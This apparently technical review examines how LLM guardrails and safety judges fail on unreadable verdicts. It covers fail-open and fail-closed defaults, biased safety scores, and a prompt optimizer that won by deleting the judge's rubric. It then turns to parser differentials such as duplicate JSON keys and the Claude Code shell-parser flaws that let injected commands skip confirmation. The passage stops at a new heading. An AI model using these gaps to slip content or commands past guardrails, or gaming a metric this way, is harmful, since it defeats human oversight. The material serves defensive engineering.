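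Three other models (two from the Qwen3 family and Microsoft's Phi-4) wrote clean JSON but gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, and they caught at most 2% of the unsafe replies. Anyone who chose a judge by its parse rate would have picked one of these. Only the seventh model, Gemma 4 26B, both kept the format and used the low end of the scale, but it caught only 31% of the failures.

A verdict can also be partly missing. The first version of the judge that Keeman and Keeman trained wrote its six scores and then closed the JSON, nearly always omitting the last field, a crisis flag that operators use to identify conversations a human should look at. The flag's agreement with the target labels fell from 0.65 before training to 0.03 after, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving the flag away from the end of the JSON raised agreement to 0.84.

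A parser that checked only for valid JSON would have accepted those outputs. If the program then read a missing flag as "no crisis", it would have failed open on the most urgent field while all the other scores looked normal. It's safer to require each field by name and choose each field's default separately.

Sometimes the model answers, but the program reads the wrong field. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases using a local copy of Gemma 4. Unless Chen explicitly turned off the model's built-in reasoning, the serving software put the generated text in a separate "thinking" field and left the response field empty. Chen calls this a silent failure and now turns reasoning off in every call. A guardrail that reads one field of a reasoning model's output could fail the same way after a model upgrade alone.

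### Pipelines that rarely fail

Some pipelines have almost no parse failures, even without an enforced format. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same prompts to chatbots many times to estimate how often they respond unsafely. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, labelled 72,620 responses, and the parser recovered a label from every one.

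The parser was lenient. It removed any formatting marks around the JSON, took the first text between braces, and accepted common variants of the field names. If that failed, it searched the answer for any permitted label. It recorded "unknown", which counted as a safety failure, only if this search also failed. The count of zero "unknown" verdicts therefore means that the parser always found a label, but some answers may have been malformed and labelled only through the search.

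The order of the fields probably helped, because the judge's prompt asked for the label first and the explanation last, so an answer cut off at the 200-token limit would still have contained its label. The test prompts covered subjects such as weapons and child abuse, so the judge must have rarely refused, or its refusals must have contained a word that the parser read as a label. But most of the responses were to the same 90 or so test prompts. If failures depend on the prompt, the result is better evidence about those 90 than about the millions a deployed guard would receive.

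Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used identical prompt instructions to ask each judge for JSON, parsed the output tolerantly and retried up to twice. Three of their four main judges returned a readable verdict every time, but the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, returned malformed JSON for many items. Enforcing a schema during generation can also help. The failures in Ayyagari's study nearly disappeared after a switch to enforced formats, which a later section covers.

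### Choosing a default

After a parse failure, a program can let the content through (fail open), block it (fail closed), run the guard again, or record a separate "unknown" value and send the case to someone else.

NVIDIA's parsers generally fail closed, but a program can fail open by accident. Mozilla.ai's rule for Llama Guard, for example, would treat an empty answer as approval because it doesn't contain "unsafe". In a critique loop, where a program searches for the output with the best score, a badly chosen default score can make the program select an output whose verdict it couldn't parse.

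Retrying works well if failures are random. If each attempt independently fails 5% of the time, three attempts all fail only about once in 8,000 messages. But Weng and colleagues still had 153 unreadable verdicts out of 735 from Gemini 3 Flash after two retries. Independent attempts would each have to fail about 59% of the time to produce that many. More likely, certain inputs fail repeatedly, especially at temperature zero, where the model makes nearly the same choices each time. Claude's refusals on the same two prompts fit this pattern. A retry that changes something, such as raising the token limit after a truncated answer, seems more promising than one that repeats the same call. The program still needs a default for when the last attempt fails.

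A separate "unknown" value keeps a missing verdict from being mistaken for a real one. In Chen's system, every model-driven step has a field for abstaining, and the step that checks a diagnosis can end without a verdict. This happened for 14 of 1,122 patients, and the program then used fixed rules to estimate the diagnosis's reliability instead.

The same system shows why operators should count how often a fallback is used. Its last step writes a summary for the doctor, and code rejects any summary that cites anything outside the patient's record of evidence. If one retry also fails, the program uses a fixed template instead, which happened for 75.1% of patients. The system worked as designed, but a user who saw only the finished summaries might not realise how few of them the model had written.

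### What each default costs

The downside of a default depends on four rates. Among messages with a readable verdict, let r be the guard's recall (the share of harmful messages it labels unsafe) and f its false-positive rate (the share of benign messages it labels unsafe). Let p_h and p_b be the parse-failure rates on harmful and benign messages.

If the program fails open, it blocks a harmful message only when the verdict is readable and correct, which has probability r(1 − p_h). It therefore misses a share 1 − r(1 − p_h) of harmful messages and wrongly blocks a share f(1 − p_b) of benign ones.

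If the program fails closed, it blocks every message whose verdict it can't parse. A harmful message then gets through only when its verdict is readable but wrong, which happens for a share (1 − r)(1 − p_h) of harmful messages. Here p_h is the share of harmful messages whose verdicts can't be parsed, and r is the share of the rest that the model correctly flags. The program also wrongly blocks a share f(1 − p_b) + p_b of benign messages, where p_b is the share whose verdicts can't be parsed and f is the share of the rest that the model wrongly flags.

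In this example, 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, r = 0.90, f = 0.02 and both parse-failure rates are 0.05. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful messages get through and how many of the 9,900 benign ones the program blocks. It also shows these counts if p_h rises to 0.30 and everything else stays the same. The last row assumes that human reviewers see every unreadable case and make no mistakes.

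| After a parse failure | Harmful let through, p_h = 0.05 | Harmful let through, p_h = 0.30 | Benign blocked, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No parse failures at all) | 10 | 10 | 198 |
| Fail open | 14.5 | 37 | 188 |
| Fail closed | 9.5 | 7 | 683 |
| Send to perfect reviewers | 9.5 | 7 | 188 |

With equal failure rates, failing closed stops five more harmful messages per 10,000 than failing open, but it also blocks 495 more benign ones, or 99 for each extra harmful message stopped. An operator who sees hundreds of complaints but not the five missed messages will be tempted to switch to failing open, the habit MITRE warns about. Human review avoids the choice, but someone has to read 500 of every 10,000 messages while users wait.

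The two defaults differ by exactly p_h in missed harmful messages and exactly p_b in blocked benign ones. Because r and f cancel out when the formulas are subtracted, a better guard model doesn't settle which default to use. The choice depends on how often the guard's verdict can't be read for each kind of message, how common harmful messages are, and how much worse it is to miss a harmful message than to block a benign one.

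When p_h rises to 0.30, failing open misses 37 harmful messages instead of 14.5. Failing closed is now much easier to justify, because it blocks only 16.5 benign messages for each extra harmful one it stops. Harmful messages are such a small part of the traffic that the overall parse-failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.25%, so a dashboard that tracked only that rate would show almost no change.

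Such a concentration is plausible because refusals are more likely on harmful content, and a reasoning guard may need more tokens for difficult cases. Deliberate misuse would be worse, because if someone could reliably cause parse failures, p_h for their messages would be close to 1, and a guardrail that failed open would stop almost none of those messages.

Failing closed can make a broken guard look good. In the table, the guardrail lets through fewer harmful messages when p_h is 0.30 than when it is 0.05, because every unreadable verdict becomes a block. If every verdict were unreadable, the guardrail would block all messages and so miss no harmful ones. Any report of recall for the whole guardrail should therefore include the number of benign messages blocked, and preferably the number of parse failures.

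### Safety scores with missing verdicts

When researchers use a judge to measure safety, they usually drop the items with unreadable verdicts and calculate the score from the rest. This is harmless only if the dropped items resemble the others.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are unsafe. The judge is always right when its verdict is readable, but the parser loses 30% of the verdicts on unsafe responses and 5% of those on safe ones. Researchers who drop the missing verdicts have 900 left, 140 of them unsafe, and report an unsafe rate of 15.6% when the true rate is 20%. If they instead counted all 100 missing verdicts first as safe and then as unsafe, they would get a range from 14% to 24%, which contains the true rate.

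Weng and colleagues report a range of this kind. They tested whether judges' verdicts on an AI agent's actions change when the safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Three annotators confirmed that each rewording was equivalent. The researchers compared each verdict under the original policy with the verdicts under three rewordings, measured how often it flipped, and subtracted the judge's jitter, the rate at which its verdicts differed on identical inputs.

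The Gemini 3 Flash test started with 300 items, but 55 were dropped because their jitter could not be measured. The remaining 245 items gave 735 comparisons, of which 153 had malformed JSON under the reworded policy. The flip rate was 7.6% above jitter for the 582 readable comparisons alone, and 26.6% when all 153 malformed ones were counted as flips.

The counts support these figures. Before subtracting the 1.1% jitter, the flip rate among the 582 readable comparisons was about 8.7%, or 51 flips. Counting the 153 unreadable comparisons as flips gives 204 out of 735, which is 27.8%, or about 26.7% after subtracting jitter. The small difference from the reported figure is due to rounding.

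The paper calls 26.6% a worst case, but that figure leaves out the 55 dropped items, which would have given another 165 comparisons. If all of those had flipped too, the rate would be about 40%. The 7.6% figure isn't the best case either, because it assumes that unreadable verdicts would have flipped as often as readable ones. If none of them had flipped, the rate over all 900 comparisons would be about 5%. The paper's appendix makes this second adjustment in a proof, but the headline range doesn't include it. The data are therefore compatible with any rate from about 5% to 40%.

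The treatment of missing verdicts also affects which judge looks worst. Weng and colleagues combine their results into a consistency score from 0 to 1, where higher is more consistent. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 0.03 and 0.41, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28. In one appendix passage, they call Gemini the least consistent judge across its entire range, which can't be right because 0.41 is higher than 0.28. In another passage, they correctly say that the order depends on how parse failures are counted.

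Parse-failure rates can also change quickly. In the original data, about 21% of Gemini's comparisons were unreadable. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test later, they reported a range of 3.2% to 17.7%, which implies a rate of about 16%. With a different base policy, the range was 1.9% to 12.3%, which implies about 11%. They note that providers may have updated their models between the two rounds, so an operator can't rely indefinitely on a single measurement.

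### Reporting parse failures

The simplest proposal is to publish counts of missing and unreadable verdicts. Weng and colleagues suggest a "Judge Card" for any result that depends on an LLM judge. It lists the model version and test date, the format setting, the parsing and retry rules, the number of unreadable items, and the result both with and without the missing verdicts. Menezes and colleagues changed their reports to show how many scores went into each average and how many times the judge refused. They recommend recording refusals for each item, which would have exposed their two unscored prompts immediately. Berriche and colleagues want invalid responses reported as standard, and their software stores the raw outputs next to the extracted answers.

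Ayyagari goes further, proposing a protocol that stops a run if more than 1% of its verdicts are unreadable, or more than 0.5% after the first repetition. The protocol also includes at least five runs of each judge, with a confidence interval for how often its verdicts change. A deployed guardrail can't simply stop, but it could alert an operator at a similar threshold.

However, a limit on the overall failure rate is a weak safeguard when harmful content is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, the guard could fail on almost all of them and still stay under a 1% limit. The Judge Card has the same gap, because it includes the total number of failures but doesn't separate harmful items from benign ones. Measuring p_h and p_b separately requires only a labelled test set and a count for each group, but the harmful group has to be large. If a guard has no parse failures on 100 harmful messages,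 its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmful messages with no failures.

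## Critique and grading loops that act on parsed feedback

A critique or grading loop uses the parsed verdict to decide which draft to revise, which candidate to keep, or which behaviour to reinforce in training. A misread verdict can therefore affect every later round, whereas in a single check it affects only one message. If a candidate causes a misreading that raises its own score, the loop will tend to keep that candidate.

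Prompt optimizers repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version that scores best. *GEPA in depth* documents GEPA, an optimizer in DSPy, an open-source library for building software out of language model calls. GEPA scores each candidate prompt on a set of examples, shows a language model some low-scoring results, and asks it for a better instruction. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest overall score. If the scoring code crashes on an example, GEPA by default records a 0.0 and counts it like any other score.

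A candidate's measured score is its true quality plus any error the judge and the parser add. Even if those errors average to zero over all candidates, the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one whose error raised its score. This effect grows as the loop tries more candidates.

### A broken prompt that won

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype of such a loop. A judge model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. An optimizer model rewrote the judge's instructions, reran the judge, and kept the version with the lowest mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's scores and a set of reference scores.

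In one rewrite, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder string. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without any of the expected JSON fields. The parser raised errors, and the error handler silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step chose the prompt with the missing rubric as the winner, which only a human audit caught.

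Every component worked as programmed. A default score of 3 may be tolerable if one answer in a hundred is unreadable and nobody is selecting on the result. But here the default was part of the metric, and the optimizer found a prompt that triggered it on every item.

Wahi's explanation is that the original judge gave scattered 4s and 5s, while a flat 3 was closer to the human average. These invented scores for eight codebases show how that can happen:

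| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |
| Working judge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.125 |
| Parser default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 |

The working judge scores codebases too high but mostly ranks them correctly. Of the 25 pairs with different human scores, it orders 20 correctly, ties five and reverses none. Its error is still higher than that of a constant score of 3, which can't distinguish between codebases. Subtracting 1 from all the judge's scores would cut its error to 0.375.

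If a judge gives every response the same score, its mean absolute error is lowest when that score is the median of the human scores. The error is then the average distance of the human scores from their median, so a default at the median beats any judge whose mean absolute error is larger than that. On a five-point scale, a default of 3 has a good chance of being at or near the median.

A partial parsing failure can produce an even lower error. If the parser failed only on C, D and E in the example, the error would be 0.75, lower than in either row of the table. This failure would also be harder to notice, because most of the scores would be real. For this metric, it is safer to assign the largest possible error to each unreadable item by default. The fully broken prompt would then have an error of 3.0 and rank last.

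### Correct answers that scored zero

Wahi also reports the opposite failure. A rewritten prompt asked for a "list of findings" where the old one had asked for a JSON object. The model under evaluation returned a valid JSON list and classified everything correctly. The scoring script crashed because it looked up a field by name, which works on an object but not on a list. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the new prompt got a pass rate of 0% and the loop immediately rolled it back.

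This mistake is less dangerous because the loop keeps a prompt that already worked. But it can also mislead the optimizer. If a GEPA metric returns only a number, the model proposing the next instruction gets the low score without the reason for it. GEPA can add format failures to the feedback, but this option is off by default. A message such as "expected an object, got a list" would give the optimizer a chance to fix the format and keep the improvement.

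Scoring unreadable answers as zero doesn't stop an optimizer from producing more of them. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA and two other optimizers on prompts that told a model to return a single JSON object and nothing else. The accuracy metric accepted the first JSON object anywhere in the output and gave zero if there was none. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, unreadable outputs rose from 0.7% under the original prompt to 29.5% under the optimized ones. Accuracy also rose, from 19% to between 41% and 54%.

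The optimized prompts led the model to reason before it wrote the JSON, but the experiment limited outputs to 200 tokens. All 1,629 unreadable outputs used all 200. The reasoning apparently raised accuracy by more than the zeros for unreadable outputs lowered it, so the optimizers kept these prompts. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every output was readable and accuracy rose to between 55% and 64%. They did this analysis after seeing the main results, and only one of their three tasks showed a large effect.

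The original prompt also told the model to answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer, but the accuracy metric did not score these abstentions. At 200 tokens, the share of unanswerable questions with a readable abstention fell from 89% to between 22% and 58%, depending on the optimizer. At 1,024 tokens, it was back to about 89%. The share fell because the program couldn't read the model's abstentions, not because the model had become more willing to guess. A team that tuned a guard model's prompt for accuracy could have the same problem and would not be able to detect it from the accuracy score alone.

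### Self-critique under an enforced schema

A loop can also feed back a diagnosis instead of a score. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, corrects itself better on HotpotQA questions when its self-critique has to follow a schema. The model had up to five attempts at each question. An evaluator marked each answer right or wrong, and after a wrong answer the model wrote a critique that went into its memory for the next attempt.

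In the control condition, the critique was free text. In the other condition, it had to be JSON with an error type and a correction rule, and the software enforced this during generation. The model had to choose one of five error types: looking in the wrong passage, failing to link two facts, inventing facts, reasoning badly, or reaching the right conclusion in the wrong format.

Zhou wanted questions that needed self-correction, but in a pilot the model solved 631 of 1,000 on its first attempt. The final 100 questions were 55 that the free-text system had solved on its second to fifth attempt and 45 that it had never solved.

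Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the enforced schema. Of the questions, 23 were answered correctly only with free text and 11 only with the schema. McNemar's test, which uses only these 34 questions, gives a p-value of about 0.059. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm.

The diagnoses were much more lopsided, with 96 of the 100 first critiques naming a formatting error and four naming a retrieval error. On 58 questions, the model repeated the same formatting error on every permitted attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and argues that satisfying the schema used up capacity that the small model needed to find deeper mistakes. The critiques were always valid JSON, so a parser would have reported no failures.

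Some of the formatting diagnoses were probably correct, however. Zhou describes an evaluator that compares meanings, but elsewhere says that evaluation relied on rigid string matching. In one example, the reference answer was "three centuries" and the evaluator marked the model's answer, "Three", wrong. The free-text critique correctly identified the phrasing as the only problem, but the model repeated "Three" and failed again. The schema version produced a rule giving the exact wording to use, and the next attempt passed. Zhou names strict matching as the main reason for the skew. If it caused most of the failures, "wrong format" was often the right diagnosis.

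Truncation may account for others. Each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens. In Zhou's longest example, which asks whether the band Lawson or American Music Club has more members, the free-text system's first attempt stops mid-sentence before giving an answer. The schema version's first critique of the same question was that the attempt had no final answer in the required form. None of the five error types covers an answer that ran out of tokens, so a formatting error would be the closest match.

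The rest of that example looks like a parsing error that the loop fed back to the model. The schema version gave the correct answer, Lawson, on its second attempt, but the log records a failure and shows the extracted answer only as an ellipsis. Zhou may have shortened the log, or the program may have failed to read the answer. The model then diagnosed a retrieval error and wrongly wrote that American Music Club probably had more members. On its third attempt it considered and rejected this advice, answered Lawson again and passed. Zhou presents the retrieval diagnosis as the moment the model found its deeper mistake, but the log suggests that the model had made no mistake on its second attempt.

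The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhou chose the questions based on the free-text system's own results. That selection should give the system 55% accuracy, but the paper reports 50% and doesn't explain the gap. If the 55 solved questions were overrepresented and the system had solved some of them by luck, even a rerun of the same system should score lower on average. The schema condition also added the five error types and an instruction to report only the earliest error. Separating the schema's effect from that of the categories would require a third condition with the same instructions but no schema enforcement. Larger models may also behave differently.

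### Mechanical checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's main remedy is to let simple code overrule the judge. In the later version of the system, called PROCTOR, an optimizer proposes a change to a prompt, code runs mechanical checks on it, and a second model called the Teacher reviews it. The system applies the change only if it passes every check and the Teacher approves it, and keeps it only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall afterwards.

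The checks limit how many instructions and examples a change can add, and they reject instructions to use tools. They also confirm that the new prompt still parses and that its declared output format hasn't changed, which directly addresses the list-of-findings crash.

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher approved but that lowered the pass rate in testing, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three involved tool instructions and two involved too many examples. One was a "canary" alarm, which goes off when a model passes a test case that no honest answer could pass. The last was the placeholder rubric, but Wahi writes that the loop promoted that prompt and a person caught it, so it shouldn't count as a success for the checks.

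These counts show that the checks fired, but not how much they helped, because Wahi didn't run the same loops without them. The two rejections for too many examples were partly the system's fault, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per change while the code rejected more than one.

Han and Kim tested two simpler gates in a controlled experiment, and both hurt accuracy. The first gate accepted a new prompt only if it caused no net increase in violations of any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, which eliminated the entire accuracy gain. The second gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and gave the optimizer the reason as feedback. With GEPA, this raised the share of strictly valid outputs from 19% to 74% but lowered accuracy from 54% to 47%. With the optimizer TextGrad, valid outputs rose from 64% to 78% and accuracy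 fell from 52% to 38%. The third optimizer returned the original prompt every time.

Part of the trouble was that the format check was too strict. More than 90% of the original prompt's outputs failed it, mostly because the model wrapped otherwise good JSON in code-formatting marks that a parser could safely strip. A check that has the final say on changes needs rules that match what the application can read, or it will reject useful changes over harmless formatting differences.

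Mechanical checks are also useful when the judge's output is readable. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that models whose training had damaged their ability to write code still got high judge-based scores, even though Python couldn't parse many of their answers. The measure counted a question as solved if the judge approved any one of several attempts. If the judge had an independent 30% chance of approving each answer, ten attempts would yield at least one approval on 97% of questions. The paper recommends reporting every judge score alongside the share of answers that parse.

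Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found a similar gap in a revision loop. A model converted images of tables into HTML, and a judge returned a score and a list of errors in JSON, a format the provider's software enforced. Over eight rounds, average similarity to the correct tables fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on financial documents and barely changed on a second dataset. The judge gave the same score to different outputs in 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs, so the tie-breaking rule often determined which output was selected. On the financial tables, choosing the earliest of the top-scoring outputs lowered average similarity by 0.006 compared with keeping the first draft, and choosing the latest lowered it by 0.018. Kim concludes that such loops need at least a deterministic check for changes to a table's structure.

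Code can also select which verdicts to recheck. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, fixed rules sent suspicious positive scores to a second judge. The second judge found 143 of them unsupported, and the benchmark reset those to zero. The audit covered only positive scores, so it would not have helped the correct answers in the unexpected JSON list.

### Reasoning before the score

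Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, including tighter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, produced no lasting gain. In the sixth round, Wahi changed only the order of the output fields, so that the judge wrote its rationale before its score. The judge then matched the reference scores exactly on 28 of 54 codebases, up from 23 in the previous round and 25 at the start. Its mean absolute error fell to 0.57, from 0.72 and 0.67 respectively.

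This probably happens because a judge that writes its score first then produces reasons to justify it. But the gain over the original prompt is three codebases, from single runs with one family of models. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated against their scores scored the rest.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers indirect support. When researchers told judges to give a verdict with no explanation, weaker models became much less consistent, while some of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved on hard cases. The experiment removed the reasoning instead of moving it, so it doesn't test the order of the fields. Putting the reasoning first also needs a higher token limit, as the HotpotQA results show.

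### Stopping the run

The simplest remedy for the placeholder incident is to treat an unreadable verdict as an error instead of a score. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports this. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats a grader model as part of the measuring instrument. It distinguishes a wrong answer from the instrument's failure to produce a reading, in which case scoring code can raise an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that, like Ayyagari's protocol, stops the run once errors pass a chosen threshold, such as 10% of samples.

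That threshold would have stopped Wahi's loop immediately, because every verdict under the placeholder prompt was unreadable. It would still let through a prompt that broke the parser on 5% of items. UK AISI presents the threshold as a setting for developers to choose and doesn't claim measured benefits for it. The case for it therefore rests on reasoning, while output order and mechanical gates are supported by at least small experiments.

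Stopping is also the wrong response to some parse errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that the response should depend on who is responsible for the unreadable file. If an AI agent wrote it, the loop should reject the work and let the agent try again. If the file belongs to the check, the loop should stop, because the check can't evaluate anything. By this rule, Wahi's loop should have rejected the placeholder prompt and carried on, because the optimizer's change caused the failure.

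Responsibility for a parsing failure is harder to assign in training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from a judge and gave a response zero reward if the parser couldn't read the judge's output. This prevents the model from earning reward by confusing the judge, but it can punish a good response for the judge's mistake. For each of 32 responses to the same question, their method takes the reward, subtracts the average of the other 31 and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 32 deserved 0.7 and the judge's output was unreadable for one, that response's adjusted reward would be about −5.7 and each of the others' about +0.2, so training would push the model strongly away from an answer that was as good as the rest.

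Bhattarai and colleagues describe the zero as a safeguard and did not measure its effect separately. Leaving the response out would avoid the unfair penalty, but it would also let a model escape low scores by writing answers that the judge can't handle. Judging the response again would help show whether the response or the judge caused the failure. If the judge fails repeatedly on one response but handles the other 31 without trouble, the response is probably the cause.

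## When the guardrail and the application parse the same output differently

The application parses the model's output again with its own code and acts on that result, so the guardrail's approval is valid only where the two parses agree. A disagreement between them is a parser differential, like the one that defeated Android's signature check. It can let unsafe content through even if the guardrail correctly classifies what it parsed and the program reads the verdict correctly.

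### The two-parser condition

Let y be the model's output, P_guard(y) the value that the guardrail extracts and checks, and P_app(y) the value that the application extracts and acts on. Let S be the set of values that the policy permits. The guardrail releases y if P_guard(y) is in S, but the operator needs P_app(y) to be in S. The check gives that assurance if, for every y it releases,

P_guard(y) = P_app(y)

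This is slightly more than safety requires. Two different readings do no harm if the policy permits both, and an output that the application can't parse usually does nothing. The dangerous case is an output that the guardrail reads as something in S and the application reads as something outside S.

Retraining the guard wouldn't help in this case, since it may have correctly judged its own reading of the output. The case would still look like a failure of judgement in the earlier breakdown of residual risk, because the guard wrote "safe" and the program read "safe".

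Proving that two parsers agree is rarely possible. The limit that Momot and colleagues describe applies only to whether two grammars accept the same strings. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith point out that it matters more whether both grammars also build the same structure from each string, and that a program can decide this for any two context-free grammars. But few parsers have a written grammar to compare. Ali and Smith found one that was a call to grep, a command-line tool that searches text for a keyword. Two programs can also build the same structure and still interpret it differently, for example because one ignores a field that the other uses.

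### A repeated key

The JSON standard leaves room for a simple disagreement. Suppose an office assistant can send jobs to a printer, the policy allows at most 10 copies, and the model writes this tool call:

`{"copies": 2, "copies": 200}`

The text fits JSON's grammar. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) recommends that the names in an object be unique but doesn't require it, and warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives repeated names. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair. In practice, there are also programs that keep the first value. The table shows what happens to the print job under three of these four behaviours.

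| Guardrail's parser | Guardrail's decision | Application keeps the first value | Application keeps the last value | Application rejects the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first value | Approves 2 copies | Prints 2 | Prints 200 | Prints nothing |
| Keeps the last value | Blocks 200 copies | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| Rejects the object | Blocks | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |

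The output breaks the policy only when the guardrail keeps the first value and the application keeps the last. If the model had written the 200 first, the failure would occur when the guardrail keeps the last value and the application keeps the first, so neither rule is safer in itself. If the guardrail is a language model, it receives both values, and no written rule determines which one it judges.

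To close this gap, Douglas Crockford, who created JSON, suggested in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) that parsers should reject repeated keys and that any parser which accepted them must take the last. Bray's 2017 text contains no such rule. A parallel specification, TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, doesn't require unique names either and leaves the meaning of repeated names to whoever uses the format. In October 2025 a reader reported the difference between the two documents as an error, and RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that the report was rejected the next day.

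Even a parser that rejects repeated keys may not comply with Bray's specification, which also requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar. Some developers also repeat keys on purpose. Bishop Fox, a security company, found people using the first copy as a comment and the second for the real value.

Products have differed in how they handle duplicate keys in a JSON object. In *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, Hatlen (2017) reported that the MySQL database kept the first value and asked for it to keep the last. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), the Go language's original JSON library keeps the last value, while the second version rejects duplicates. An upgrade can therefore change how a program reads an object even if the program's own code stays the same.

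Broader surveys found disagreements well beyond repeated keys. A 2016 survey on seriot.ch tested a range of parsers on a collection that grew to more than 300 files and found no two that behaved alike. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 popular parsers in five programming languages. The study's software generated JSON texts for 24 hours, ran each through all the parsers, and compared the results. It collected 29,266 valid texts that at least two parsers read differently.

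That number is a poor guide to how often ordinary messages cause trouble, because the software was searching for disagreements and many of the texts trigger the same few bugs. The researchers sorted them into eight classes. They also found two groups of parsers with complete agreement within each group, one with eight members and one with the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. This is more encouraging than the 2016 result, probably because Möller and colleagues left out invalid JSON, where parsers have more freedom to differ.

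### Syntax that only one side accepts

"The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format" (Bray) lets parsers accept text that isn't valid JSON, and many do, commonly allowing comments and a comma after the last item. If a guardrail's parser rejects such text and the guardrail treats it as ordinary prose, but the application's parser accepts it as a tool call, the guardrail applies the wrong policy.

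Field names and numbers can cause the same trouble in valid JSON. Go's original library ignores capitalization in field names, so it would treat `Copies` as `copies`, and a guardrail that checks for the exact name would miss it. Möller and colleagues give the example of the integer 12345678901234567, which some parsers return exactly, some round, and some reduce to 4294967296. Bray expects programs to agree exactly only on integers up to 2^53 − 1, or about nine quadrillion. One Java library drops any field whose value is null. A program that later reads the field may use a default instead, which would be bad for a field like the crisis flag in Keeman and Keeman's judge.

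Shell commands have a far more complicated syntax than JSON, and differences in how programs parse them have caused serious flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to confirm a command unless its own parser classifies the command as not needing confirmation. The shell then parses the command again and runs it. Four advisories published within six months describe errors in the agent's parser: INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), Tenable's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026).

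| Flaw | Published | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54795 | August 2025 | An untrusted command could run without confirmation | Version 1.0.20 |
| CVE-2025-58764 | September 2025 | An untrusted command could run without confirmation | Version 1.0.105 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | December 2025 | A command could pass the read-only check and run arbitrary code | Update to the latest version |
| CVE-2026-24887 | February 2026 | An untrusted command could run without confirmation | Version 2.0.72 |

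INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the August flaw at 8.7 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) gives the September flaw the same score. The February flaw scored 7.7, and Intruder lists its fix. To exploit any of the four flaws reliably, an attacker had to get text into the material the agent was reading. Agents often read files and web pages written by strangers, so this is a smaller obstacle than it may sound.

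Each fix removed some disagreements between the agent's parser and the shell, but others turned up. Other agents have the same design. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found a structural gap in the command filters of ten of the eleven agents it examined. A filter that reads commands as text has to reproduce the shell's behaviour closely enough never to mistake a dangerous command for a safe one, which is difficult.

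### Repair on one side

Programs that read model output often repair it, because models leave out braces and add stray text. Broadwater's parser, for example, took the first text between braces. Repair is fairly harmless when only one program reads the output, but a guardrail and an application may repair the same output differently, or only one of them may repair it.

Suppose the model reaches its token limit and the tool call ends at `{"copies": 20`. A strict guardrail can't parse this. If it then checks the text as a chat message, it will find nothing offensive and release the text. If the application's parser then adds the missing brace, the printer makes 20 copies, twice the number allowed.

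A guardrail can also repair its own copy and forward the original. AISIX is a gateway, a program that passes messages between applications and model providers and can run guardrails on them. According to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX replaces invalid bytes in an audio transcript with a placeholder character so that the guardrail can read it, but the user would receive the original bytes, which nothing has checked. AISIX therefore refuses the transcript if a guardrail that covers responses fails closed. For some other traffic, including the responses of batch jobs, it scans the repaired copy and forwards the original without refusing it or recording the problem.

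### Text that changes after the check

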